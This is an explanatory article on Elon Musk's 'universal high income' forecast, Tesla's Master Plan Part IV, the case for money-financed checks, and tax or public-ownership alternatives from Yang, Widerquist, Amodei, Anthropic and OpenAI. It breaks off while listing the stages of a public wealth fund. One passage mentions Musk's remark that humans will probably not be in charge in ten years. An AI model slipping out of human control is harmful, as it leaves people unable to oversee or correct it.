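# Sustainable abundance and universal high income: proposals for the transition from automation, and the role of emergency cash payments

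## What the proposal is and where it came from

Sustainable abundance is a name for a future in which artificial intelligence (AI), robots and clean energy make goods and services plentiful for everyone. Tesla, the American maker of electric cars and batteries, uses the phrase to describe its aims. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, also predicts that machines will do the work and people will live well without needing a job, on what he calls a universal high income. Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, and others in the technology industry hold similar views. They expect a disorderly transition from today's economy, during which governments would send people cash, as many did in the COVID-19 pandemic.

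### Basic, high and emergency payments

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment of the same amount to every person, without a work or means test, meant to cover basic needs. A universal high income (UHI) would also go to everyone, but it would be large enough for a comfortable or affluent life. Musk has not said how large. Fortune (2026) found little in his statements beyond the idea that the money would come without conditions, usually from the government. The closest he has come to giving a figure is the remark quoted in the headline of NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*.

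An emergency cash transfer is a temporary payment from government to households during a shock, with few or no conditions. In 2020 and 2021, the US government made three rounds of these payments, commonly known as stimulus payments, to most households.

Suppose a basic income pays $1,000 a month and a high income pays $8,000. A Denver project paid homeless people the smaller amount each month for a year, as McGlauflin and Abrams reported in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* (2023). The larger amount is purely illustrative. A couple with no other income would receive $24,000 a year from the basic income and $192,000 from the high income, compared with $2,000 from a single emergency payment of $1,000 each. For every million people, the basic income would cost the government $12 billion a year and the high income $96 billion.

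The political philosopher Karl Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, regards the new name as little more than a rebranding. "Basic" can mean just enough for basic needs, in which case a UHI differs from a UBI. It can also mean a base underneath whatever else a person earns, and that base can be set at any level. In this second sense a UHI is a generous UBI, and Widerquist notes that supporters of basic income have argued for decades for the highest sustainable level.

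This seems right as a description of the payment, but the two camps picture different economies around it. Widerquist imagines a market economy where people earn money on top of the payment, so anyone living on it alone has the lowest income in the country. Musk imagines an economy where hardly anyone needs to earn, so the payment would be most people's entire income.

### How a basic income became a high one

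Musk first used the ordinary term, saying in a November 2016 CNBC interview that there was "a pretty good chance we end up with a universal basic income" because of automation. Morris (2016), in *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*, gave the economic reasoning common among supporters at the time. As industries automate, they need less labor while their machines produce a steady surplus, and unless someone redistributes that surplus, inequality grows until it threatens social stability. Redistribution was therefore part of the idea from the start. According to McGlauflin and Abrams, Musk repeated the expectation in 2018 and again in 2021, when he announced that Tesla was working on a robot.

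Musk introduced the phrase "universal high income" in November 2023, after the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. He was speaking in public with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, who asked about jobs. In the transcript, Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*, Musk predicts that "there will come a point where no job is needed" and compares AI to a genie that grants unlimited wishes. He then says, "We won't have universal basic income. We'll have universal high income," and describes an "age of abundance" with no shortage of goods and services.

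Musk did not explain how the two incomes differ, as McGlauflin and Abrams pointed out at the time. The context suggests he meant that incomes would be high because things would be plentiful. He named no payer, payment or tax, and "income" in this exchange means something close to access to goods. McGlauflin and Abrams wondered whether he was following peers such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who had attacked basic income a few weeks earlier, but nothing in the conversation supports that. Sunak, not Musk, raised the problem of the transition, remarking that governments would have to help people through the time "between now and then".

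Musk was also linked to a proposal for government checks that had no connection to automation. In February 2025 he was leading a drive to cut federal spending, with a target of $2 trillion. Supporters suggested returning about a fifth of the savings to taxpaying households in checks of about $5,000. If the drive met its target, that would be $400 billion, enough for 80 million checks. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump loved the idea, that budget experts thought savings on that scale highly unlikely, and that economists feared a repeat of the stimulus payments would fuel inflation.

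### Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV*

Tesla put the phrase "sustainable abundance" at the center of *Master Plan Part IV* (2025), released that September. Crouse (2025), in *Tesla Unveils ‘Master Plan Part IV’ With Focus on Sustainable Abundance*, summarized the company's three earlier plans: the 2006 plan was to use the profits of a sports car to build cheaper cars, the 2016 plan added solar roofs and self-driving, and the 2023 plan was a detailed paper on moving the world to sustainable energy. Crouse found fewer specific goals in the fourth plan than in the third. The fourth is a short statement of principles that begins with the claim that "growth is infinite" and includes no production targets, delivery dates or prices.

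What Tesla does promise falls under labor, mobility and energy:

- On labor, the humanoid robot Optimus is to take over monotonous and dangerous tasks and give people more time for what they love.
- On mobility, autonomous vehicles are to make transport cheaper, safer, easier to get and less polluting, above all in dense cities.
- On energy, solar generation and large batteries are to make clean electricity more available, more reliable and more affordable.

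The plan contains no income policy. Tesla writes of "economic growth shared by all" but does not explain how it would be shared, and the words "income", "wage", "tax", "cash" and "government" do not occur in the document. The omission matters most for the promise about labor, because more free time benefits only people who still have an income. The plan also does not assume that work will disappear. Tesla cites the semiconductor and the internet as inventions that created more jobs, and speaks of opportunities for people to use their skills. Someone who read only this document would expect cheaper goods and better jobs, but no universal income.

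Four months later, on Tesla's January 2026 earnings call, Musk announced that the company's mission was now "amazing abundance" and tied the change to a future of universal high income, according to CapEdge's *TSLA* transcript. Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, also includes the new mission but again does not mention universal high income.

The forecast became a policy proposal in April 2026, when Musk called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" and argued that this would not cause inflation. The Washington Times (2026) took the checks to be for Americans who lose their jobs to AI, although a universal payment would go to everyone. Musk has since repeated the forecast at the White House, as Stanciuc reported in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (2026). He also repeated it at Tesla's shareholder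 meeting in December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). More than a year after the plan, 24matins still found the promised abundance almost impossible to define in concrete terms (*Tesla promet toujours l’« abondance » sans dire à quoi elle ressemble*, 2026).

### Lost wages and falling prices

In late 2026 AI is much further along in computer work than in manual work. The best models write software, analyze documents and complete long tasks with little supervision. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Musk expects a useful Optimus robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, and Tesla staff still have to move the company's stuck driverless cars by remote control. This gap explains why people in the industry expect displacement, the loss of jobs or earnings as machines take over people's tasks, to begin in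 offices. Musk told an interviewer that AI could already do "probably half or more" of the jobs that involve no "shaping atoms" (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that long-term income support will probably be necessary if displacement turns out to be large and permanently lowers the demand for labor (quoted in Knight, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, 2026). Widerquist objects that half a century of automation has left unemployment no higher than in the 1960s, and that the damage has shown up in low wages and insecurity.

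If Musk is right about the order of events, many people would lose their wages before robots had made housing or food any cheaper. How badly that would hurt them depends on the difference between money income and real income. Money income is the number of dollars a person receives. Real income is what those dollars buy:

real income = money income ÷ price level

The price level is the average price of the things people buy, set at 1 in the starting year. If all prices halve, an income of $1,000 a month buys what $2,000 bought before, so real income is $2,000. If all prices rise eightfold, an income of $8,000 a month buys only what $1,000 bought before. A government can therefore raise money incomes as fast as it can send out checks, but it can raise everyone's real income only if there is more to buy.

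Accounts of Musk's proposal include two ways people could reach a high income. In the one Semafor describes, robots produce so much that prices fall until everyone can afford a good life. In the other, the federal government sends people checks. More output tends to lower prices and more spending tends to raise them, and much of the later dispute is about which effect would be larger.

Because the price level is an average, making only some goods cheaper can raise real income only so far. Suppose a household with $2,000 a month spends $1,000 on rent and $1,000 on things robots can make. If the robot-made goods become 80 percent cheaper and the rent stays the same, the same purchases cost $1,200, and the household's money goes 1.67 times as far. Even if those goods became free, its money would go only twice as far. In general, when a share *s* of a budget goes to things that do not get cheaper,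 falling prices can multiply real income, measured by the old shopping basket, by at most 1/*s*. Musk expects machines to overcome this limit too. In a 2025 interview that Fortune (2025) covered, he said that money loses its relevance once AI and robotics can satisfy all human needs.

Until then, a person who loses a job loses money income at once and gains real income only as prices fall, perhaps years later. Emergency cash transfers are meant to cover that gap. Musk and Diamandis would have the government issue new money and send it to households, because they expect machine output to grow faster than spending. Others would provide a lasting income. Amodei suggests funding it from taxes, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favors publicly owned shares in the wealth that AI creates, according to Knight. Those who expect most people to go on working would give temporary aid to displaced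 workers and see no need yet to plan for a universal income.

Five questions divide them:

- What did the pandemic payments, the nearest precedent, do to household finances and to prices?
- Could machines raise output fast enough for a government to issue money on this scale without causing inflation?
- Does cash prevent unrest among people who have lost their work?
- How large a permanent income could a country finance?
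- Do temporary payments stop when the emergency is over, or do they turn into a permanent income?

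## Issuing money until prices fall: the case made by Musk and Diamandis

Musk gave his fullest account of the idea in January 2026 on Moonshots, a podcast that Diamandis hosts with Dave Blundin. In the transcript that The Singju Post (2026) published, Diamandis asks how a universal high income would work. Musk calls it a good question, invites ideas, and admits that he has not "got this all figured out". His argument comes in pieces over a three-hour conversation. Put in order, it has five steps:

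1. AI takes over office work first, because that work needs no physical action, and companies run by AI drive the others out of business.
2. A difficult period of about three to seven years follows, with unrest and growing prosperity at the same time.
3. Government moves too slowly to steer AI, but it can send people money, as it did in the pandemic.
4. Machines increase output faster than governments increase the money supply, so prices fall.
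5. Goods and services become so plentiful that money loses its importance.

### Office work and the difficult years

Musk expects office jobs to go first because AI doesn't need a body to type or move a mouse. In January, most of the people whose work he thought AI could already do still had their jobs. He attributed this to inertia, saying that companies keep working in the old way until a rival that uses more AI takes their customers.

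Musk gives the example of human computers, people whose job was to calculate. Companies once filled whole buildings with them to work out things like the interest on bank accounts. One laptop with a spreadsheet now does more than several hundred of them could. Musk adds that a spreadsheet with even a few cells calculated by hand could not compete with a fully automatic one, and concludes that "companies that are entirely AI will demolish companies that are not". The comparison fits work that a machine can do from beginning to end, but fits less well where a customer wants to meet someone or the law requires a person to take responsibility.

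Diamandis placed the second step in "the next three to seven years". He told Musk that this period worried him but the long run did not. Musk agreed that the transition would be bumpy and predicted "radical change, social unrest and immense prosperity simultaneously". Diamandis had asked earlier how to reach universal high income instead of social unrest, and Musk had answered, "Why not both?" He thinks so much change at once will frighten people, even as they get more of what they want.

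Musk does not expect the government to manage any of this. He said that AI is moving at least ten times faster than government, and that the one thing government can do is "just issue people money". His two precedents were the COVID checks and the $1,776 that President Trump had recently sent to members of the military. He suggested checks for everybody and began to wonder how large each person's should be, but dropped the question when Blundin remarked on the complexity. Musk said the government could send "random amounts of money" and nobody would starve.

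The checks at this stage are emergency cash transfers meant to prevent hunger, which is a much lower aim than providing a high income. The high income would come later, from falling prices. The COVID checks are a precedent only for sending money, because Congress authorized those payments and the Treasury borrowed to make them, whereas Musk would have the government create the money.

### Why prices would fall

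Musk's "best guess" in January was that people would get their high income through lower prices. He treats the price level as a ratio:

price level = money supply ÷ output

If the money supply, output and prices all start at 1, prices rise to 2 when the money supply doubles and output stays the same, and fall to 0.5 when output doubles and the money supply stays the same. The formula works only if people spend each dollar as often as they did before.

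How much money a government could create without raising prices therefore depends on how fast output grows. In March 2026, Musk told Diamandis that the economy would be more than ten times its current size in ten years, which he called "a fairly comfortable prediction" as long as nothing like a third world war intervened (transcript of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, *Elon Musk*, 2026). Tenfold growth in ten years would require a steady rate of about 26 percent a year. The table applies Musk's formula to a tenfold increase in output, for three rates of money supply growth.

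| Yearly growth of the money supply | Money supply after ten years | Output after ten years | Price level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.6 times as large | 10 times as large | 0.26 |
| 20 percent | 6.2 times as large | 10 times as large | 0.62 |
| 30 percent | 13.8 times as large | 10 times as large | 1.38 |

In the first two rows, the government creates a great deal of money and prices still fall. Economists call a payment to households a money-financed transfer if the government funds it with newly created money rather than taxes or borrowing. Productivity-led deflation is their term for a fall in the general price level that happens because output grows faster than spending. Musk predicts that this deflation would make the transfers harmless.

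He expects such fast growth mainly because of robots. In January he said that a humanoid robot's usefulness depends on three things multiplied together: the AI software, the AI chips and the dexterity of the machine. If each doubled, the robot would be eight times as useful. Robots would then build more robots. Diamandis said that once machines do all the work, a product costs little more than its materials and electricity. They applied this to medicine, where Musk predicted that within about three years Tesla's Optimus robots would be better surgeons than the best humans and would probably outnumber all human surgeons. Musk did accept that growth would be slowed because manufacturing is very difficult and someone still has to supply the metal.

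### Money after abundance

The last step rests on the idea that human wants are limited. In March, Musk said that AI and robots would eventually "run out of things to do for the humans", and guessed that an economy a thousand times larger than today's would already provide everything people could think to want. Money would then stop being relevant. He has named as his model Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Fortune (2026) described as stories of superintelligent machines in a world without scarcity or traditional jobs. He has also suggested that energy might serve as the currency of the future.

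On the strength of this forecast, Musk told listeners in January not to worry about saving for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years it would not matter. Fortune noted that nearly all financial professionals recommend the opposite. Their advice is better even for someone who finds Musk's forecast plausible, because being old and poor is worse than having given up a little comfort to save money that turned out not to be needed.

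Musk's confidence is also partly a choice. He said in the same interview that he had decided to look on the bright side, and that being an optimist and wrong makes for a better quality of life than being a pessimist and right. In March he put the chance of a great future at about 80 percent, perhaps more. These remarks are a reason to treat the forecast as one man's hopeful scenario rather than the result of a calculation, though they do not make it wrong.

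### From a guess to a federal policy

Over the following months, Musk said less about falling prices producing a high income by themselves and more about checks. On April 17, he posted on X that federal checks were the best remedy for unemployment caused by AI. He argued that the checks would not cause inflation because machines would add output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply" (quoted in *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks*, International Business Times, 2026). Replying directly to the post, Widerquist called this prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

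The April post presented the checks as the universal high income itself, whereas in January they were meant to keep people from starving until prices fell.

In June, Musk joined a discussion on X about government oversight of AI and wrote, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury." Mullick (2026) reported in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* that Musk again predicted deflation and again gave no funding mechanism or timeline.

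The hardest questioning came in July from Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. According to the transcript of *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk predicted that "money won't matter in 2036", though he conceded that people would need it until then. Minton Beddoes asked what people who lost their jobs would live on, and whether that would require higher taxes on capital. Musk said that the Treasury should simply issue checks. When she objected that this would cause inflation, he answered that "deflation will be the issue, not inflation", because the government could "create money in the database" and prices would still fall as long as output grew faster than the money.

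That answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier predictions. In February he expected deflation because "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output (Fortune, 2026), and in January he predicted that governments would try to create money faster and fail to keep up. But a government that creates money by changing a number in a database can create as much as it likes. Whether prices fell would then depend on how much money it issued as well as on how much the robots produced, and Musk has not proposed any limit on the amount issued.

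Fortune also raised a problem with the national debt. Musk argues that the United States will go bankrupt without AI and robots, but deflation increases the real burden of a fixed debt, since each dollar the government repays is worth more. In the middle row of the table, which follows Musk's arithmetic, prices fall by 38 percent but total spending in dollars rises 6.2 times, so a fixed debt shrinks to about a sixth of its former size relative to the economy. Fortune's warning fully applies only if the money supply hardly grows.

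### Who would pay

Musk and Diamandis began by ruling out taxes. "This is not about taxation and redistribution," Diamandis said in January, and he suggested renaming the idea "universal high stuff", because people would receive goods and services more than income. A few minutes later he was less sure. He said company profits would soar if the cost of labor fell to nothing, and asked whether the government would tax those profits and pay them out. "Someone needs to be buying it," he said of everything the machines would make. Musk replied with his advice about retirement savings instead of answering.

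Musk came closer to an answer in July, when he was asked whether he should pay more tax to fund transfer programs. He said he already paid a lot, expected to pay "many trillions in tax", and was fine with that. The Economist's own article about the interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, set this remark beside a suggestion that large-scale redistribution may prove necessary, so a reader could easily take it as an offer to fund the checks.

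The transcript supports a narrower reading, in which the trillions are what Musk expects to owe under present law as his companies grow. He went on to say that his stock options are taxed at about 45 percent and that what remains when he dies will be taxed at roughly the same rate, which he estimated would leave about a quarter. He did not accept the suggestion of a higher rate or a new tax, and he said that taxation too would become "somewhat irrelevant".

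The tax forecast also depends on money keeping its value for some time. If taxes eventually take three quarters of Musk's wealth, a bill of $2 trillion implies a fortune of about $2.7 trillion, compared with the $1.1 trillion that Fortune reported in June. He therefore expects his wealth to more than double while money still has value, not long before it stops mattering.

Musk has never said that taxes would pay for a universal high income, but he has also never ruled out needing them during the transition, when people would depend on the checks most.

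### Whether jobs disappear or change

Musk has been just as inconsistent about work. In March he said that Tesla planned no layoffs and would increase its headcount, and that each employee would produce far more. In July he said that AI would be able to do any job better than any person, and that work would become optional, like growing vegetables when the store sells better ones.

At the White House on September 29, Musk promised that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he receives. A reporter called out that this would not help people without a job. According to Stanciuc, Musk replied, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed." Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, summarized his position that day as being that AI would increase demand for human labor.

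Musk supported the remark with the example of buildings full of people calculating bank interest, which he had also used in January to argue that AI companies would wipe out all others. The history fits his September point better, because other kinds of work replaced the clerks' jobs. He used the example again in the July interview and said that the difference this time was the speed of change. That difference is real, but it makes the past weaker evidence for both claims.

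He could mean that jobs will change for some years and then disappear. The order matters for policy because people who change jobs need help for a few months, while people who will never work again need an income for life.

### Diamandis's monthly checks

Diamandis distinguishes emergency payments from universal high income more clearly than Musk does. In March he described two to five years of civil unrest, with "a lot of COVID like checks in the interim", until deflation led to universal high income. Musk didn't separate the two in his reply and described universal high income as "basically just issuing money to people".

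Diamandis later suggested paying perhaps $3,000 a month to people who lose their jobs and do not start businesses, according to the podcaster Altucher's account of their conversation in *The Next Big Pandemic*. The checks would be like the COVID payments but bigger. Diamandis accepts that they would bring some inflation, but he expects costs to fall faster than the checks could push prices up, because services will "demonetize", his word for becoming almost free. He expects the poorest person on Earth to have a chauffeur, the best doctor and the best tutor, all of them AI.

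A payment of $3,000 a month is $36,000 a year, well below typical full-time pay in the United States. Prices would have to fall by more than 60 percent for it to buy what $8,000 a month buys today. AI could plausibly lower the costs of transport, health care and education, but the list does not include rent and food, which a person with no wages has to pay for first.

Altucher agrees with Diamandis about the eventual outcome but doubts that the transition will go smoothly. He observes that triple-digit growth combined with large government checks has never gone smoothly anywhere. He estimates that companies would shrink to a fifth of their present staff, while people would start four to ten times as many new companies. Those new companies could in principle employ everyone who had lost a job, but Altucher expects many of them to have only one person, in which case most displaced workers would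 still need the checks.

Musk's forecast of no inflation and Diamandis's forecast of some inflation can both come true, depending on when the growth arrives. Diamandis recalled in March that Musk expected triple-digit growth to begin more than five years from then. Suppose output grows 5 percent a year for seven years and then doubles every year for three. The economy is 41 percent larger after seven years, and after ten it is 11 times as large, in line with Musk's prediction. If the government increases the money supply by 20 percent a year throughout, Musk's own formula implies that prices would rise to about 2.5 times today's level by year seven, while people were living on checks, and then fall to 45 percent below today's level by year ten.

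Diamandis has also publicized a slower timetable from Andrew Yang, who campaigned for a basic income in the 2020 presidential race. Basic Income Earth Network's *Peter Diamandis promotes Andrew Yang, UBI, and Scott Santens* reproduces the text in which Diamandis relays Yang's view. Yang expects people to need a basic income as a bridge for one to three years, followed by three to eight years of building free basic services. A universal high income would begin after that, 4 to 11 years from the start of the bridge.

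### The case at its strongest

Diamandis's remark that someone must buy the output suggests the best form of the argument, which neither man has stated. Most households rely on wages to buy things. If machines replace workers, companies can make more while their customers have less to spend. Newly created money could then replace the lost wages without raising total spending above its old level.

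In a simple example, workers earn $100 a year and spend it on 100 goods at $1 each. Machines then start doing half of the work, wages fall to $50, and output rises to 150 goods. If the owners don't spend the money they save on wages, households have only $50 to buy 150 goods, so prices collapse or goods go unsold, and companies cut production that people could have used. If the government creates $50 and sends it to households, they again have $100 to spend. The average price is 67 cents, everyone can buy more than before, and there is no inflation. The government could send a total of $100 before the average price returned to $1.

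The other advantage is speed. A tax on AI profits would need a new law, a definition of those profits and a way to stop companies from moving them abroad. Aid for displaced workers would need officials to decide who had lost a job to AI. A payment to everyone would need a list of names and bank accounts, and the US government built most of that list during the pandemic. Officials could also raise or lower the amount as prices changed.

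All this depends on some conditions that Musk and Diamandis mention only in passing or leave out:

- Output has to grow at about the same time as wages fall. If companies merely replace a worker with software that does the same amount of work, the checks add spending with no extra goods to buy.
- Companies have to pass their lower costs on to customers. Diamandis expects a crowd of new companies to force prices down, which is less likely where a few firms own the best AI systems and the data centers.
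- The owners of the machines have to save much of their new income. If they spend it, total spending does not fall and there is less of a gap for new money to fill.
- The machines have to go on working for people. Musk told The Economist that humans will probably not be in charge in ten years, and in January he introduced his account of universal high income by assuming "a benign scenario".

### What the proposal leaves open

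Musk still gave no amount in his July remarks, and Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, found no eligibility rules, funding mechanism, timetable or legislative proposal in them. Diamandis's $3,000 a month is the only figure either man has offered, and it applies to the transition.

News organizations also disagreed about who would receive the money. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* interpreted the April post as a proposal for recurring checks to every citizen, whereas The Washington Times had described aid for displaced workers. Musk's wording supports both readings, because he called the income universal and then presented it as a remedy for unemployment. At $3,000 a month, paying 10 million displaced workers would cost $360 billion a year. Paying 194 million people would cost about $7 trillion a year,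 equal to all federal spending in fiscal 2025 by Barrington's figure, and would still leave out more than 100 million Americans.

The Treasury also has no power to do what Musk asks of it. Under the US Constitution, it can spend only money that Congress has appropriated by law. It raises that money by taxing and borrowing, while the Federal Reserve, the central bank, decides how much new money to create. For the Treasury to send out money created "in the database", Congress would have to authorize the payments, and the Federal Reserve would have to cooperate or Congress would have to change its powers. Musk prefers checks because government is slow, but these checks would first require legislation, which is also slow.

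Musk has not said whether the payments should start when unemployment rises, when prices begin to fall, or on a fixed date. He expects the deflation in the future, and Barrington noted in September that US consumer prices had risen 3.4 percent. A government that waited for prices to fall might leave people without an income for years, but starting with the first layoffs would add money while prices were still rising.

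The gap is widest outside the United States. At the White House, Musk promised better medical care to "everyone in the world", and Diamandis had said in January that a robot surgeon would work just as well in Zimbabwe for the cost of the machine and its electricity. Cheap goods and services can cross borders this way, but checks from the US government would not. A country with no AI companies could issue its own money, but by Musk's formula that raises prices unless output there also rises. To raise output, the country would first have to buy or rent machines from abroad. It would need foreign currency for this, which it would have to earn by exporting things that robots elsewhere might already be making more cheaply.

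## Funding an income from taxes or public shares: Yang, Widerquist, Amodei and OpenAI

Musk and Diamandis would pay people with newly created money. Several others who think AI may make a universal income necessary would fund it from the companies and investors that AI makes rich. A government can tax them, or own shares in the companies and pass on the returns. The choice affects how soon payments can begin and who loses if AI earns less than its makers expect.

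### Yang: a basic income first

Andrew Yang doubts that a country could go straight to a universal high income. In a conversation with Diamandis and his co-hosts (Moonshots, *Andrew Yang*, 2026), he said that a basic income would probably have to come first, as "an intermediate step". His example is a 50-year-old middle manager with a mortgage and two children. Musk describes a future in which a robot does this person's chores, and Yang wants to know how the family would get through the transition to it.

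Yang campaigned in 2020 on a payment of $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. He now thinks that is probably too low and suggests about $25,000 a year for each person. He compared the old figure with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, which he put at about $84,000 per person. The 2020 payment would be 14 percent of GDP per person, and the new one 30 percent.

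In this conversation, Diamandis himself suggested the timetable of a short period of basic income followed by free services. Yang called it "very, very optimistic", but Diamandis has publicized it as Yang's.

Yang has little faith that Washington will act in time. He said it runs on a "multi-decade tape delay", partly because so many legislators are in their seventies and eighties. He still sees some chance of a political upset in 2028, but he also suggests a way to start without government. Rich people, perhaps the founders of AI companies, would give $100 million or $500 million to one locality to show what a basic income can do there. He expects individuals to do this before companies do, because shareholders would sue a company that gave its money away.

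Yang's model is a gift of about $6 billion to children's investment accounts by the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife, which Yang recalled as perhaps $250 a child. Such sums are large for philanthropy but would provide an income for relatively few people. At $25,000 a year, $500 million would support 20,000 people for one year, and the whole Dell gift would support 240,000. Yang hopes that a local success would persuade other donors and eventually the government. The gifts would therefore serve as a demonstration, and a permanent income would still need public money.

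Yang is much less clear about where that public money would come from. He called the debate about taxing billionaires "counterproductive" and predicted that a 5 percent wealth tax would make all the country's billionaires move abroad by the next day. That is surely an exaggeration. He has proposed the largest payment of anyone in this group, yet he dismissed one of the more obvious ways to fund it.

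Alexander Wissner-Gross, one of the hosts, asked Yang whether, instead of giving people cash, it would be better to make housing, health care and education so abundant that they cost almost nothing. Yang supported this, but he thought a government could put money into bank accounts far sooner than anyone could build the homes. American households spend more on housing than on anything else, and local zoning rules hold up construction even where the money is available.

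### Widerquist: somebody has to spend less

Widerquist thinks a basic income is already overdue, regardless of future automation, because most of the gains from the last half century of automation went to the richest 1 percent. He agrees with Musk that growth makes a generous income more affordable every year and that a government check is the right way to deliver it, but he objects that Musk leaves out taxes. He argues that a country can't rely on robots to increase output faster than the money supply grows every year. At some point, the people who gain from the payments will spend more, and the government will have to discourage spending by wealthier people to keep inflation in check. He thinks a well-targeted tax is the best way to do that.

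In this account a tax raises money and also reduces spending by the people who pay it. Suppose a government taxes a rich household $1,000 and gives the money to a poor one. The government's budget balances, but total spending probably rises, because the poor household spends more of each extra dollar. Economists call the share of an extra dollar that a household spends within a stated period its marginal propensity to consume. If it is 90 percent for the poor household and 50 percent for the rich one, the poor household spends $900 more and the rich one spends $500 less, so total spending rises by $400. To keep total spending unchanged, the government would have to tax the rich household $1,800.

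The choice of taxpayer affects how well a tax controls inflation. A billionaire who pays another million dollars in tax probably goes on living as before, so the tax frees up almost no goods for anyone else. A family in the top fifth may well give up a holiday or a new car. Widerquist would ask the richest 1, 10 or 20 percent of people to accept higher taxes, and the least rich people in that range matter most for controlling inflation. A tax only on the owners of AI companies would be more popular, but it would do less to hold prices down.

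Widerquist also gives a much lower cost than Yang's figure implies. He and the economist Jack Rossbach estimate that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 percent of GDP, down from over 9 percent half a century ago. He writes that 9 percent today could fund "a pretty high UBI". Yang's larger payment explains part of the gap. The rest comes from how the cost is counted, since a figure as low as 2.67 percent makes sense only as a net cost. Someone who receives $10,000 and pays $10,000 more in tax adds $10,000 to the gross cost but nothing to the net cost.

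### Amodei: income support if the jobs don't come back

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Dario Amodei expects that AI may produce very fast growth and very high inequality together, in which case the hard part will be sharing the gains. He would start by measuring job losses properly and giving employers reasons to keep people on. He would go on to long-term income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force" only if the losses proved large and lasting.

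He names universal basic income as one way to provide it. The money could come from taxes on "relevant companies" or from a higher capital gains tax, a tax on the profit from selling assets such as shares. He doesn't specify tax rates or the size of the payment. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people investments instead of an income.

Amodei had been more direct about taxing the rich in a January essay. According to Fortune (2026), he favored a progressive tax, either a general one or one aimed at the outsize profits he expects AI companies to make. He told billionaires that if they did not support a good version of the tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

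His company published its own policy framework alongside the June essay. Anthropic (2026) lists universal basic income only for the most severe of three scenarios, in which unemployment is the highest on record, and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. Possible sources of revenue include a higher capital gains tax, broad taxes on consumption, and levies on the use of AI. These levies could be based on a company's revenue, on computing power, or on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

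Anthropic looks beyond existing taxes because governments tax wages more heavily than capital income. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 25 percent and 40 is capital income taxed at 15 percent. The government collects 21. If AI doubles national income and all the growth goes to capital, wages are still 60, capital income is 140, and the government collects 36. Revenue has grown, but it has fallen from 21 percent of national income to 18 percent.

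Now suppose AI replaces workers without adding much output. National income rises to 110, and wages fall to 40. The government collects 20.5, slightly less than at the start, although many more people now need support. Amodei writes that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity", so his plan, like Musk's, depends on growth. If growth were slow, Musk's plan would risk inflation, while a government that relies on taxes would have to raise the rate on capital or pay people less, and either would be unpopular.

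The most serious objection to funding an income from taxes is that companies can move their profits to low-tax countries much more easily than workers can move house. In their survey of proposals, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect tax havens and creative accounting to defeat taxes on capital unless countries cooperate. Profits may also be slow to appear. Fortune reported in January that most companies focused on building AI models were losing a lot of money, and that Anthropic had told investors it was on track to break even by the end of 2028.

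The best reply is to tax AI where people use it. OpenAI or Anthropic can move a subsidiary to Ireland, but their American customers would stay where they are. A levy on tokens or sales would also raise money from a company that makes no profit. But customers would pay part of it through higher prices, and it would discourage some useful work.

Growiec and colleagues also find that a token tax becomes ineffective in the long run. In their model, AI software eventually earns a negligible share of national income, because anyone with the hardware can run more copies of it. The income goes to whatever remains scarce, such as chips and robots, so a government that relied on the token tax would have to switch to taxing those.

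### Altman's move from cash to ownership

Sam Altman used to be one of the best-known supporters of a basic income. After he began thinking in 2016 about how advanced AI would affect jobs, he backed an experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, TechSpot reported. He then suggested a different idea, "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of the computing power behind a future AI model. In Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, he said people could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research, and would "own like part of the productivity".

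People can't pay rent with computing power, so most would sell their portion, and the price would fall if millions sold at once. Company shares have the same appeal for Altman and are easier to live on because they can pay dividends in cash.

On April 30, 2026, Sam Altman told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as he once had. According to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, he still thought a fixed payment could be useful. But Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as saying that it "does not get at what we're really going to need". He wants collective ownership, "in compute or in equities or something else".

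His reason is that AI may upset the balance between labor and capital. Today most people share in economic growth through their wages. If that link breaks, a fixed payment can keep them out of poverty, but their income could stay the same even if the economy grew tenfold, while an owner's income grows with the profits.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI had already proposed a form of collective ownership on April 6, in a 13-page paper on industrial policy. A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns can be paid to citizens. The paper devotes one paragraph to the idea, which Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes in full. The fund would work in three stages:

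- **Seeding.** The paper leaves governments and AI companies to work out between them where the fund's first assets would come from.
- **Investing.** The fund could buy diversified, long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in the many other businesses that adopt AI.
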